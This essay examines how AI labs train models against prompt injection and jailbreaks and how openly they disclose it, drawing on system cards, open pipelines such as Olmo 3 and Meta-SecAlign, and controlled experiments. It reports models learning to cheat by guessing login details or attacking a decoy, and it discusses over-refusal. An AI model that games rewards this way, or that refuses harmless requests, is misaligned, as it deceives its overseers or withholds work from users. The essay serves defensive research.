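OpenAI is more explicit about the link between training and testing when it discusses misbehaviour without an attacker. Six days after publication, it revised the card to clarify which of these tests it had built after training ended. In one test, a model given a very hard hacking problem could cheat by attacking a decoy in the surrounding test system. OpenAI says it built no training environments to target this test, though its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This helps readers judge how far the model had to generalise from its training. The card's section on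 prompt injection has no comparable note about which kinds of page, tool and goal Astra was trained on.

### Anthropic's cards

Anthropic's training summary for Fable 5.1 is less than a page long. It lists the data sources, including text generated by other models. Only one sentence covers post-training, which aimed to produce an assistant that behaves according to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have.

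Crowdworkers help improve the models by choosing between responses, evaluating safety and carrying out adversarial testing, according to a separate paragraph. Crowdworkers also supplied Anthropic's red-teaming data in 2022, but the paragraph has no information on whether their attacks are still used for training.

Anthropic announced the next version on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, found no meaningful differences between the new card's training summary and earlier ones (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

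In its chapter on prompt injection, Anthropic reports that the model had never seen the 110 environments of a browser test during training, which makes the result more informative. This also suggests that training included other browser environments, but it doesn't show whether those contained injections.

Anthropic has been more precise about training data on other subjects. The changelog of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects a statement about ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Anthropic had trained the model on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test puzzles, and tested it on a separate, semi-private set.

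The Fable 5.1 card also describes a mistake in reinforcement learning. Some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and related cheating then appeared in environments outside training. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from future runs. The card's chapter on prompt injection has no similar account of what training on attacks rewarded or what the model learned from it.

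Its test results, by contrast, are very detailed, and the table gives those for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan, whose benchmark OpenAI also used, supplied the attacks or the attacker in every test except the browser one. The probes are separate detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attack success without probes | Attack success with probes |
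|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from competitions | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%; 0 of 110, with a second filter on the agent's actions |

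Gray Swan trained both coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, an advantage few real attackers would have. The stronger one also trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers it a useful stress test and plans to make it the main coding benchmark in future cards.

All the successful attacks behind the 56.87% figure were on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than on Fable 5.1. Anthropic runs a classifier that checks requests for cybersecurity risks and can pass them to Opus 4.8. In this test it diverted about 64% of the requests, and nearly nine in ten of the attacks in them worked. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may still be less secure than this suggests, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and the remaining injections may have been easier to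 resist.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the classifier switched on because its customers use it that way. The result therefore helps customers judge the risk of using the product, but it shows much less about what safety training did for the model.

Changes in the tests also make it hard to track one model from card to card. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, based on Anthropic's July figures. In the September card, the rate for Opus 5 is 4.8%, and the rate for Fable 5 rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Between the two cards, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and began to include answers from the fallback model, so the higher rates don't by themselves show that either model became easier to attack.

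Comparisons between labs have similar problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on nearly the same number of Gray Swan's attacks from early 2026. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for OpenAI's Astra. The two models ran with different safeguards, so the gap does not isolate the effect of their training. But Anthropic's system card contains less detail about training on attacks than OpenAI's and reports the lower rate, so a lack of such detail does not indicate a weaker model.

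Resistance to injections is also a poor guide to how a model treats harmful requests from its own user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every injection test reported. Yet as a coding and computer-use agent without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with legitimate security work. A lab that trains heavily on injections may therefore still have much to do on misuse, and would need to train on different attacks to address it.

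### What the accounts leave out

The table compares the Atlas post with the two cards' training summaries and their chapters on robustness or prompt injection.

| | Atlas post | GPT-6 Astra card | Fable 5.1 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the training attacks | A model trained by reinforcement learning | GPT-Red and other automated attackers | Undisclosed |
| Training route | Adversarial training, with no further detail | Adversarial training, with a reference to the GPT-Red paper | Undisclosed |
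| Number of attacks | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Share of the post-training data | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Comparison with a model trained without attacks | None | None | None |
| Outside testers for injections | None named | Gray Swan | Gray Swan |

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a similar balance between training and testing. Of its more than 90 pages, about one covers model training and about four cover adversarial robustness, divided between cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm. One page on training leaves little room for the kind of detail that Google's researchers gave about Gemini 2.5 in 2025.

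A lab that trains on attacks without mentioning it gets the same "undisclosed" entry as a lab that doesn't train on them, so the entry is not evidence that a lab has stopped such training or never did it. Anthropic described training on attacks at length in 2022, and nothing in the Fable 5.1 card's training summary or its chapter on injections suggests that the company stopped.

The Fable 5.1 card also shows that some omissions are deliberate. Anthropic asked another Claude model to check a draft of the alignment chapter for misrepresentations and missing concerns. Anthropic told the model it wanted to be as transparent as possible but would not disclose competitively sensitive information.

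The number of attacks alone would not show how much the training helped, since He and colleagues found that a larger collection sometimes produced a weaker defender. A more useful disclosure would also give the variety of the attacks, their share of the training and the results of training without them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers a much wider range of disclosures than system cards. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator a company satisfies. The researchers ask each company to report on its own practices. For six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, they gathered the information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

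The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, which was still 4 points higher than in 2023. Greater secrecy explains only part of the fall. The researchers had changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. They had also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the average would have been about 50.

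Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM and Writer gained. Some of these losses may also come from the stricter indicators. The clearest sign of declining openness is that only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. The indicators could not directly affect this figure.

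The parts of the index closest to training on attacks cover how companies acquire their training data and what the data contains. Companies scored poorly on both in 2025, and had also tended to score poorly on data in the two earlier editions. But the scores cover training data in general, so they cannot show whether a company has failed to disclose information about attacks, web pages or licensed books.

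Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. OpenAI still published the GPT-Red paper seven months later, so a company with a low score for general openness may still publish details about training on attacks. A high score also does not guarantee such detail. IBM's 95 points, for example, do not show whether IBM trains its models on attacks.

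The five companies that release their models' weights scored higher on average than the eight that do not, both overall and in every main area of the index. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the best-known open developers, all finished in the bottom half.

Stanford CRFM scores what companies disclose about their work, and a model's weights reveal only part of that. With the weights, outsiders can run a model, attack it and train it further, but the weights contain no record of the examples used in training. A researcher could measure how well an open model resists injections and still not know whether it was trained on 1,000 attacks or 1,000,000, or whether it learned from demonstrations or reinforcement learning. The company would have to disclose that separately.

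Disclosure may depend more on who a company's customers are. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the rest for disclosing the resources and methods that go into building a model. Perhaps business customers ask for this kind of documentation before they buy.

### The European Union's training summary

The index depends on what companies choose to disclose, but the European Union requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is one such summary, for Gemma 4, a family of models with downloadable weights.

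The form has no section on post-training. Google covers it in one sentence, in a box for other characteristics of the data. The sentence lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data. These correspond to the main routes by which an attack becomes training data, so each could include attacks, but the sentence does not mention attacks.

Most of the form sorts data by origin, so a lab's attacks could fall under several headings. A jailbreak from a real conversation would count as user data, and Google states that it trains models on users' chats with its Gemini apps. An injection written by an attacker model would count as synthetic data, for which Google names the Gemini 3 family and says it may also use fine-tuned internal models. Attacks by staff red-teamers would fit under other sources, where Google includes data directly from its workforce. These headings cover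 the type and origin of the data, but not what the developer wanted the model to learn from it.

The form also includes a question about how the developer removes unwanted material. Google describes filters that may remove harmful content. But training on attacks can require a developer to keep some harmful requests, and sometimes harmful responses, so that the model learns to reject them. The form has no question about such exceptions.

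The form's questions about quantity are too broad to show how much attack data a developer used. For text, the form offers three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 attacks of 1,000 tokens each, the attacks total 100 million tokens, or 0.001% of 10 trillion. The developer could double the number of attacks, or stop using them, and would almost certainly still tick the same box.

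## Open pipelines and the argument over secrecy

A few developers publish their training examples, which the European Union's form leaves out. Outsiders can then read and count the attacks, remove some and retrain the model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, has gone further than most. For Tülu 3 in 2024 and Olmo 3 in late 2025, it released the data and code for every stage of post-training, along with checkpoints (copies of the model saved after each stage).

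### Safety data in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how Ai2 post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The safety prompts came from three public datasets, and *Olmo 3*, published a year later, lists the same three.

| Dataset | Contents | Tülu 3, fine-tuning | Tülu 3, DPO | Olmo 3 Instruct, fine-tuning | Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO |
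|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Harmful and harmless requests, plain or dressed up as jailbreaks | 50,000 | 26,356 | 49,965 | 12,431 |
| WildGuardMix | Direct and adversarial requests from models, users and annotators | 50,000 | 26,356 | 49,373 | 12,037 |
| CoCoNot | Requests a model should decline or question, with acceptable look-alikes | 10,983 | 10,983 | 10,957 | 2,203 |
| Share of all prompts | | 11.8% | 15.0% | 5.1% | 10.3% |

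WildJailbreak contains 262,000 synthetic prompts with responses, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). Its harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks serve as borderline data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset obeyed 1.7% of the harmful adversarial test prompts from the same source and refused 1.6% of the harmless ones. The model refused only 86.8% of jailbreaks from another source, so some of what it learned was probably specific to the style of its training data.

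Ai2 tested the value of the three datasets by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 without them. The model's average score on six safety tests was 74.7, compared with 93.1 when the data was included. Its average on the other eleven tests was 56.5 without the safety data and 57.1 with it, so the data did no visible harm to other skills. But Ai2 removed all the safety data at once, so the result doesn't show what the attacks contributed. An outsider could test that with fairly little compute, since fine-tuning this model took 32 GPUs for six hours.

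DPO then undid part of the gain, lowering the safety score from 93.1 to 87.2 for the 8B model and from 94.4 to 89.0 for the 70B model, even though the DPO data included safety prompts. The way Ai2 chose the better response may have contributed. GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harmlessness, so a fluent harmful answer could beat a refusal. Safety scores fell slightly further during the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

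Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data also cover mathematics, coding, precise instructions and general chat, with no safety category. During development, Ai2 tested the effect of adding safety data to a base mix of 100,000 examples, using an older model. Adding the data lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.0 in the recipe for the Instruct version, but raised the average over nine tests from 39.2 to 40.9 in the recipe for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think. These tests measured skills other than safety. The results suggest that Tülu 3's lack of side effects depended on the rest of its training mix.

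Because Ai2 released the checkpoints, outsiders could also test its account of safety. Ai2's own safety score rose slightly during DPO for both 7B versions of Olmo 3, but *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that DPO made both versions give unsafe answers more often on two other benchmarks. On one of these, AILuminate, the Instruct version's rate of unsafe answers rose from 4.8% after fine-tuning to 9.8% at the end of training. The base model's rate was 35.4%, so post-training as a whole still made the model much safer. Outsiders could not have seen that an earlier stage was safer if Ai2 had released only the finished model.

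Open data also let others replace the safety component. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) started with Olmo's fine-tuning data, removed everything derived from WildGuardMix and every reply that opened with a refusal, and added its own safety examples. The researchers kept the ordinary data because these safety examples paired short requests almost entirely with refusals, which could have taught the model to refuse short requests in general.

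### Tracing a behaviour to its preference pairs

About half of the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct came from a shortcut called delta learning. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen response, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected response. The larger model usually writes the better answer, but no judge checks which answer is safer. If the larger model complies with a harmful request and the smaller one refuses, the pair trains Olmo to comply.

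Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found pairs with this flaw in Olmo's data (Ai2, 2026). Preference training had improved Olmo's general capabilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. It then changed the data and measured whether the problem shrank.

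Before anyone runs the full training, Goodfire's method predicts which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen, so it can find changes that nobody thought to test for. For example, one cluster of preference pairs made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

Ai2's account includes no figures for how much the repairs helped, and Ai2 has an interest in showing that its open data are useful. Still, the study depended on materials that no system card contains. Goodfire needed the individual preference pairs to find suspect ones, the checkpoint from before DPO to measure the change, and the training recipe to test a repair.

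Other researchers have traced sycophancy in the same way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7B Olmo's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled during DPO. Training only on the delta-learning pairs raised the rate more than training only on pairs chosen by a GPT judge.

### Meta-SecAlign: preference pairs from injected inputs

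Olmo's safety datasets consist of user requests, so they give a model little practice against instructions hidden in a web page. SecAlign, the open defence that trains on preference pairs, addresses that problem. However, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that it badly damaged larger models' performance as agents, and they revised the method.

Both versions start from ordinary exercises, each with an instruction and some text to apply it to. The researchers insert the instruction from one exercise into the text of another. In the revised version, they use the model's own response to the clean exercise as the chosen response and its response to the inserted instruction as the rejected one, then train the model on these pairs with DPO. Nobody has to write an answer, and none of the inserted instructions is harmful in itself.

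The original SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the text, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the trained agent sometimes returned nothing. The revised version puts about half of the injections at the beginning. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
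|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without attacks, AgentDojo (tool use) | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Tasks completed without attacks, WASP (web browsing) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent (tool use) | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Attack success, adaptive attack on AlpacaFarm (instruction-following) | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect score against attacks on AgentDojo means little, because its agent completes only 6.2% of its tasks and rarely does anything an attacker could exploit. Meta-SecAlign is slightly less secure but works as an agent. It also correctly rewrote sentences containing harmless commands 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model.

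The adaptive attack in the last row uses the model's gradients to search for text that makes the model obey the injection. It still worked in nearly half of the cases, and Chen and colleagues say they have not solved prompt injection.

Llama 3.3 completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks after the new training, up from 59.8%. In the logs, the original model often failed to call a tool or kept repeating calls, and the new training removed both faults. The researchers could not determine why because they did not know how Meta had post-trained the model. Other models showed no such improvement. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, completed 89.7% of the tasks before the training and 87.6% afterwards, while the attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

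### IH-Challenge: open tasks from a closed lab

OpenAI has released part of its training material. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes this dataset of conflicting instructions, which OpenAI also used in its GPT-Red experiments. Each task has a higher-ranked instruction, a Python program that checks whether the response obeys it, and an empty slot for the attack. During training, a frozen attacker model without safety training fills the slot. Like GPT-Red, it tests its drafts on the current defender.

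OpenAI released the tasks and the checking programs, but outsiders have to supply their own attacker. Using programs avoids the mistakes a judge model can make when grading. Guo and colleagues show cases in which a judge model scored a win for the attacker although the defender had followed the higher-ranked instruction. But the dataset leaves out jailbreaks, which such programs can't grade.

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on the tasks, and its average resistance over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also paid 127 people to attack the model and revise their attacks as they went. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model. Against the trained model, they made more attempts per task but succeeded on only 11.7%. But after the training, GPT-5-Mini's win rate against the older model o1 on everyday questions fell from 71% to 66%.

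IH-Challenge also provides the clearest test of borderline prompts in these pipelines. In one group of tasks, the attacker rewrites a harmless request so that it looks forbidden, and the defender fails if it refuses. Training without this group raised average resistance from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the score for avoiding over-refusal from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness in sensitive conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%.

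Some of the most impressive results are the hardest to check. Training on IH-Challenge raised GPT-5-Mini's resistance to prompt injections from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test set, and from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. The two results are compatible because the original model had less room to improve on the public benchmark, but outsiders can repeat only the public test. They can train an open model on IH-Challenge, but they can't retrain GPT-5-Mini because OpenAI hasn't released its weights.

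### How far results from open pipelines carry over

Most of these experiments used models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Findings about how training goes wrong, such as the shortcut that models learned from SecAlign, are more likely to apply to the largest models than exact attack success rates are, though a larger model might learn a different shortcut.

Public attack sets also become outdated. Olmo 3 was trained in late 2025 on jailbreak datasets from 2024, and anyone designing a new attack can read them first. A lab with its own attacker can replace its attacks whenever the model improves.

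Compute limits what open developers can try. Ai2 stopped the long reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3.1 Think for lack of compute, although the model was still improving. Meta-SecAlign trains on simple injections that never change, whereas OpenAI had enough compute for the long self-play run behind GPT-Red.

Open developers also have little data on how people attack real products. Ai2 uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots, but Ai2 has no equivalent for attacks on agents with access to e-mail or files. OpenAI, by contrast, could check GPT-5-Mini against a private set of questions representative of ChatGPT conversations.

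Even the open pipelines rely partly on closed models. GPT-4o generated many of Tülu 3's responses and judged its preference pairs. An outsider can retrain on the stored data, but may not be able to regenerate it once OpenAI retires that version of GPT-4o.

### The case for keeping attacks closed

The most serious argument for secrecy is that publishing working attacks saves attackers the trouble of finding them. Other models might still be vulnerable even if the lab's own model might be safe by the time of publication. Many of the attacks that an early version of GPT-Red found against one model also worked on others.

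Supporters of openness can reply that large collections of attacks are already public, including Anthropic's from 2022, and that new attacks can be cheap to produce, as Google's researchers found with Gemini 2.0. This argument is stronger for old jailbreaks than for new attacks on agents. A tested injection could let someone with no skill steal data, and GPT-Red can find attacks that human red-teamers miss.

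Labs also have reason to keep their tests secret, because a published test can end up in training data, even by accident. Ai2 found overlaps between its safety tests and its training data, and removed 5.4% of the WildChat conversations it had planned to use, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 0.7% of WildJailbreak. But Ai2 could find the overlaps because it had both the tests and the data, and outsiders can repeat the check because both are public. When a lab keeps its training data closed, outsiders have to trust that it checked for overlaps. This argument for secrecy also applies more to tests than to training attacks, although the two are hard to separate when one attacker model writes both.

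Labs also have a financial reason to keep their attacks secret. Guo and colleagues usually offered a bounty of $510 for each combination of model and type of task, on top of the attackers' basic pay, and training an attacker like GPT-Red costs far more. A lab that publishes its attacks gives this work to its competitors. Anthropic has said that it withholds competitively sensitive information from its system cards.

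The public might welcome that outcome, since competitors' models would become safer too. A lab could answer that it would then have less reason to pay for the next collection. Cost is a good reason to withhold the attacks, but a weaker one to withhold their number, their types or the results of training without them, which would help competitors much less. Even these facts have some commercial value, because finding the right mix takes many experiments.

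### The case for openness

Outsiders can't check most published test results, let alone claims about training. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 100,000 results for 5,816 models, from AI tests of every kind. In 96.5% of cases, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

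A lab can reply that outsiders are free to attack its released model, whatever the model was trained on. That is a good answer to doubts about how robust the model is, but it doesn't explain why the model is that robust.

Errors may also last longer when fewer people can look for them. Goodfire found that some preference pairs Ai2 had already used taught harmful behaviour, and a closed lab's data could contain similar pairs. But publication does not guarantee that anyone will act on the findings. Safety fell during DPO in the 2024 results for Tülu 3, and a year later the safety score of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct fell from 92.1 to 88.9 at the same stage. A closed lab's staff can also inspect their own data, with more compute and a better view of real attacks.

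Secrecy may also lead academics to study the wrong pipeline. Much open work trains small models on fixed preference pairs, while OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with attackers that adapt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models need reinforcement learning on their own responses, generated during training, which Meta-SecAlign does not use. Labs can point out that they publish methods, and IH-Challenge gives academics a realistic place to start. But IH-Challenge covers conflicts between instructions in a chat and leaves out the web pages, e-mails and files through which attackers reach agents.

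Labs have strong reasons to withhold working attacks and tests still in use. They have much weaker reasons to withhold attack counts and categories, or comparisons with a model trained without the attacks, because publishing these would let readers judge a lab's claims without giving attackers much help.

### Middle courses

Labs could disclose more without publishing everything. Each of these four options would let outsiders check different claims.

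| Option | What outsiders could check | What they would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open method, closed attacks | Whether the method works on another model | Whether it explains the lab's own results |
| Delayed release | Whether past attacks were varied, correctly labelled and separate from the tests | How well the current model resists attacks |
| Access for vetted testers | Whether the model resists new attacks and still does legitimate work | The testers' competence and independence |
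| A test fixed in advance by a published hash | Whether the lab changed the test after seeing the results | Whether the test was hard, and whether the lab trained on it |

IH-Challenge makes its method public but not its attacks. Outsiders can inspect the checking programs for mistakes and train their own models on the tasks. But if their results are worse than OpenAI's, they can't tell whether the method is less effective than reported or their own attacker is too weak.

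Software companies often fix a flaw before they publish its details. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI, with a public identifier for each safety flaw that a developer has fixed. Outsiders could then test whether the fix works.

The comparison with software has limits, because a reworded attack may still succeed after a model has learned to resist the original. Models with downloadable weights also stay in use without being fixed. A lab could begin by releasing attacks that no longer work on current models. For example, GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition, so releasing them would pose little risk to its users, though perhaps more to users of older models.

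*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of access, from early models without safety measures to the finished product. Testing the finished product gives the most realistic picture of the risk to users, but it happens after release. Testing early models can show what a model is capable of, although these models don't represent what users will get.

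To find out what training on attacks contributed, testers would need two checkpoints that differ only in that training. Ahmad and colleagues note that models without the usual safety measures may not exist by default, and that providing them takes extra resources. A lab could use fewer resources by running the comparison on a smaller model, though the result might not hold for the larger one. The public would still depend on the testers' report, and on how much of it the lab let them publish.

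A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. A lab could publish the hash of a secret test before training a model and later give the test to an auditor or the public. Anyone with the file could then recompute the hash to confirm that the test had not changed. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend hashes for a related purpose, to show that nobody has tampered with a dataset between stages.

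A lab could still cheat by committing to many tests and revealing only the best result. If attacks succeed 5% of the time and the lab prepares 20 tests of 100 attacks each, the chance that at least one test shows a success rate of 1% or less is about 53%. The lab would therefore have to say in advance how many tests it had prepared and report all the results.

A hash also can't show that the lab kept the test out of training. An independent organisation could solve that problem by writing the test, publishing the hash and keeping the file to itself until the model was finished. If it then ran the test on two checkpoints, one trained with the attacks and one without, outsiders would have good evidence of what the training achieved without the lab having to publish its attacks.

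## Controlled experiments on training with attacks

The labs' system cards don't compare checkpoints that differ only in whether the model trained on attacks. Researchers have made many such comparisons on small open models, where they can change one part of the training and keep the rest the same. Most of these experiments start from a finished chat model and add a short stage of safety training.

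### Preference training on jailbreaks

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) studied how few attacks are enough to train a model to resist jailbreaking. They collected 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics, rewrote them in 18 published jailbreak styles, and used a language model to rewrite them in two more. The resulting dataset, Egida, has 61,830 prompts.

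Four open chat models answered the training prompts: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Each unsafe answer became the rejected response in a DPO pair, and a safe answer from an unrelated model became the chosen one. Each model therefore trained on between 2,153 and 6,410 of its own unsafe answers.

The test used three topics and nine attack styles that were absent from training. Attack success rates fell by 10% to 30%. For three of the four models, most of the reduction came from the first 2,000 pairs, while the smaller Qwen model improved steadily as the data grew. At cloud prices, the longest training runs would have cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

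The baseline is the model before the extra training, so the result shows that training on the pairs works, but not how much the jailbreak styles contributed. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did vary the number of styles from 1 to 12 and the number of topics from 1 to 6. More variety helped in some cases, but the number of pairs mattered more.

Larger training sets also caused over-refusal in the Llama models. With nearly 4,000 pairs, the 70-billion-parameter model refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The researchers then added data from other sources, and with 50,000 pairs the smaller Llama refused up to 35% of such prompts and up to 70% of a harder set. The larger Qwen hardly changed. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe requests into this kind of training, which the labs do. But their chosen responses were all refusals, and their Llama results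 support the labs' practice.

In *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the attacks. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Anthropic's public harmlessness data, which has 42,537 training prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. One version of each model received ordinary DPO on the original prompts. For other versions, an attacker reworded the prompts before training.

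Earlier methods, SEAS among them, relied on a safety classifier to detect harm. Wang and colleagues read the effect of an attack from the defender's own probabilities. For a reworded prompt $x'$, with $y_w$ as the preferred response and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the attacker's reward is

$$R(x') = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x')} - \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x')}$$

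The first term is large when the rewording makes the defender much more likely to give the bad response than the good one. The second term subtracts part of the effect the same rewording has on the untrained reference model. Suppose the log-probability of the bad response is higher than that of the good one by 1 nat under the defender and by 2 nats under the reference model. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the reward is $1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.6$.

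The attacker writes eight versions of each prompt. The defender trains with DPO on the version with the highest reward, and the attacker trains with DPO to prefer that version to the one with the lowest reward. The table gives the results for Mistral.

| Training | Direct harmful requests | Requests reworded by a model | Computer-optimised strings | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
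| None | 56.3% | 46.3% | 67.5% | 20.0% |
| DPO on the original prompts | 32.5% | 33.0% | 58.8% | 29.3% |
| DPO with a fixed attacker | 31.3% | 30.5% | 55.0% | 31.6% |
| DPO with a trained attacker | 11.3% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 40.9% |

Compared with ordinary DPO, training against an attacker that never learned helped very little, while training against one that kept learning cut the success rate of direct requests by almost two thirds. This comparison is better evidence for the value of attacks than anything in the labs' papers, because every row after the first starts from the same preference data. However, the best defender also refused twice as many harmless prompts as the original model, so part of its robustness probably comes from being more ready to refuse in general.

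Llama 3 left less room for improvement. Before the extra training, it refused 44% of the harmless prompts, and direct requests succeeded only 7.5% of the time. Ordinary DPO and the full method both lowered the success rate of direct requests to 6.25%. The trained attacker made a clear difference on only one of the four attack types, rewordings written using examples of successful attacks. These succeeded 15% of the time after ordinary DPO and 6.25% after the full method.

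### Training attacker and defender together

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* tested simultaneous training of an attacker and a defender with a method called Self-RedTeam, in which a single network plays both roles. As attacker, it disguises harmful and harmless requests, much as AdvGame's attacker does. Training used 26,000 requests from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful, and a judge model called WildGuard scored the outcomes.

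The case for the method starts from a theorem about a simplified, zero-sum version of the game. The defender can always refuse, and a typical reward model scores a bare refusal at about zero. At an equilibrium the defender cannot gain by changing its behaviour, so its reward on every prompt is at least what a refusal would earn. Since only unsafe responses score below zero, every response at equilibrium is safe. As with AdvGame's proof, there is no guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

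The most useful experiment compared self-play to reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Some versions also trained on 30,000 demonstrations that paired ordinary and borderline requests with the original model's own answers. The last column gives the win rate against GPT-4o on everyday instructions.

| Training | Success of WildJailbreak attacks | Success of WildGuardTest attacks | Borderline prompts answered | Win rate |
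|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 9.4% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 5.4% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and demonstrations | 50.5% | 12.2% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and demonstrations | 37.2% | 8.0% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Self-play produced the more robust model both with and without demonstrations. Without demonstrations, both methods left the model willing to answer borderline prompts but much worse at answering ordinary ones, a decline that refusal rates don't measure. Adding demonstrations restored the quality of the answers but made the model somewhat less robust.

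Self-play did not always outperform training on fixed attacks. On a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which users wrote to get a chatbot to ignore its rules, the two versions with demonstrations scored about the same (10.6% for self-play and 10.4% for fixed attacks). Adaptive attacks also remained effective. A method that plans an attack over several turns succeeded 76% of the time against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 66% of the time after self-play.

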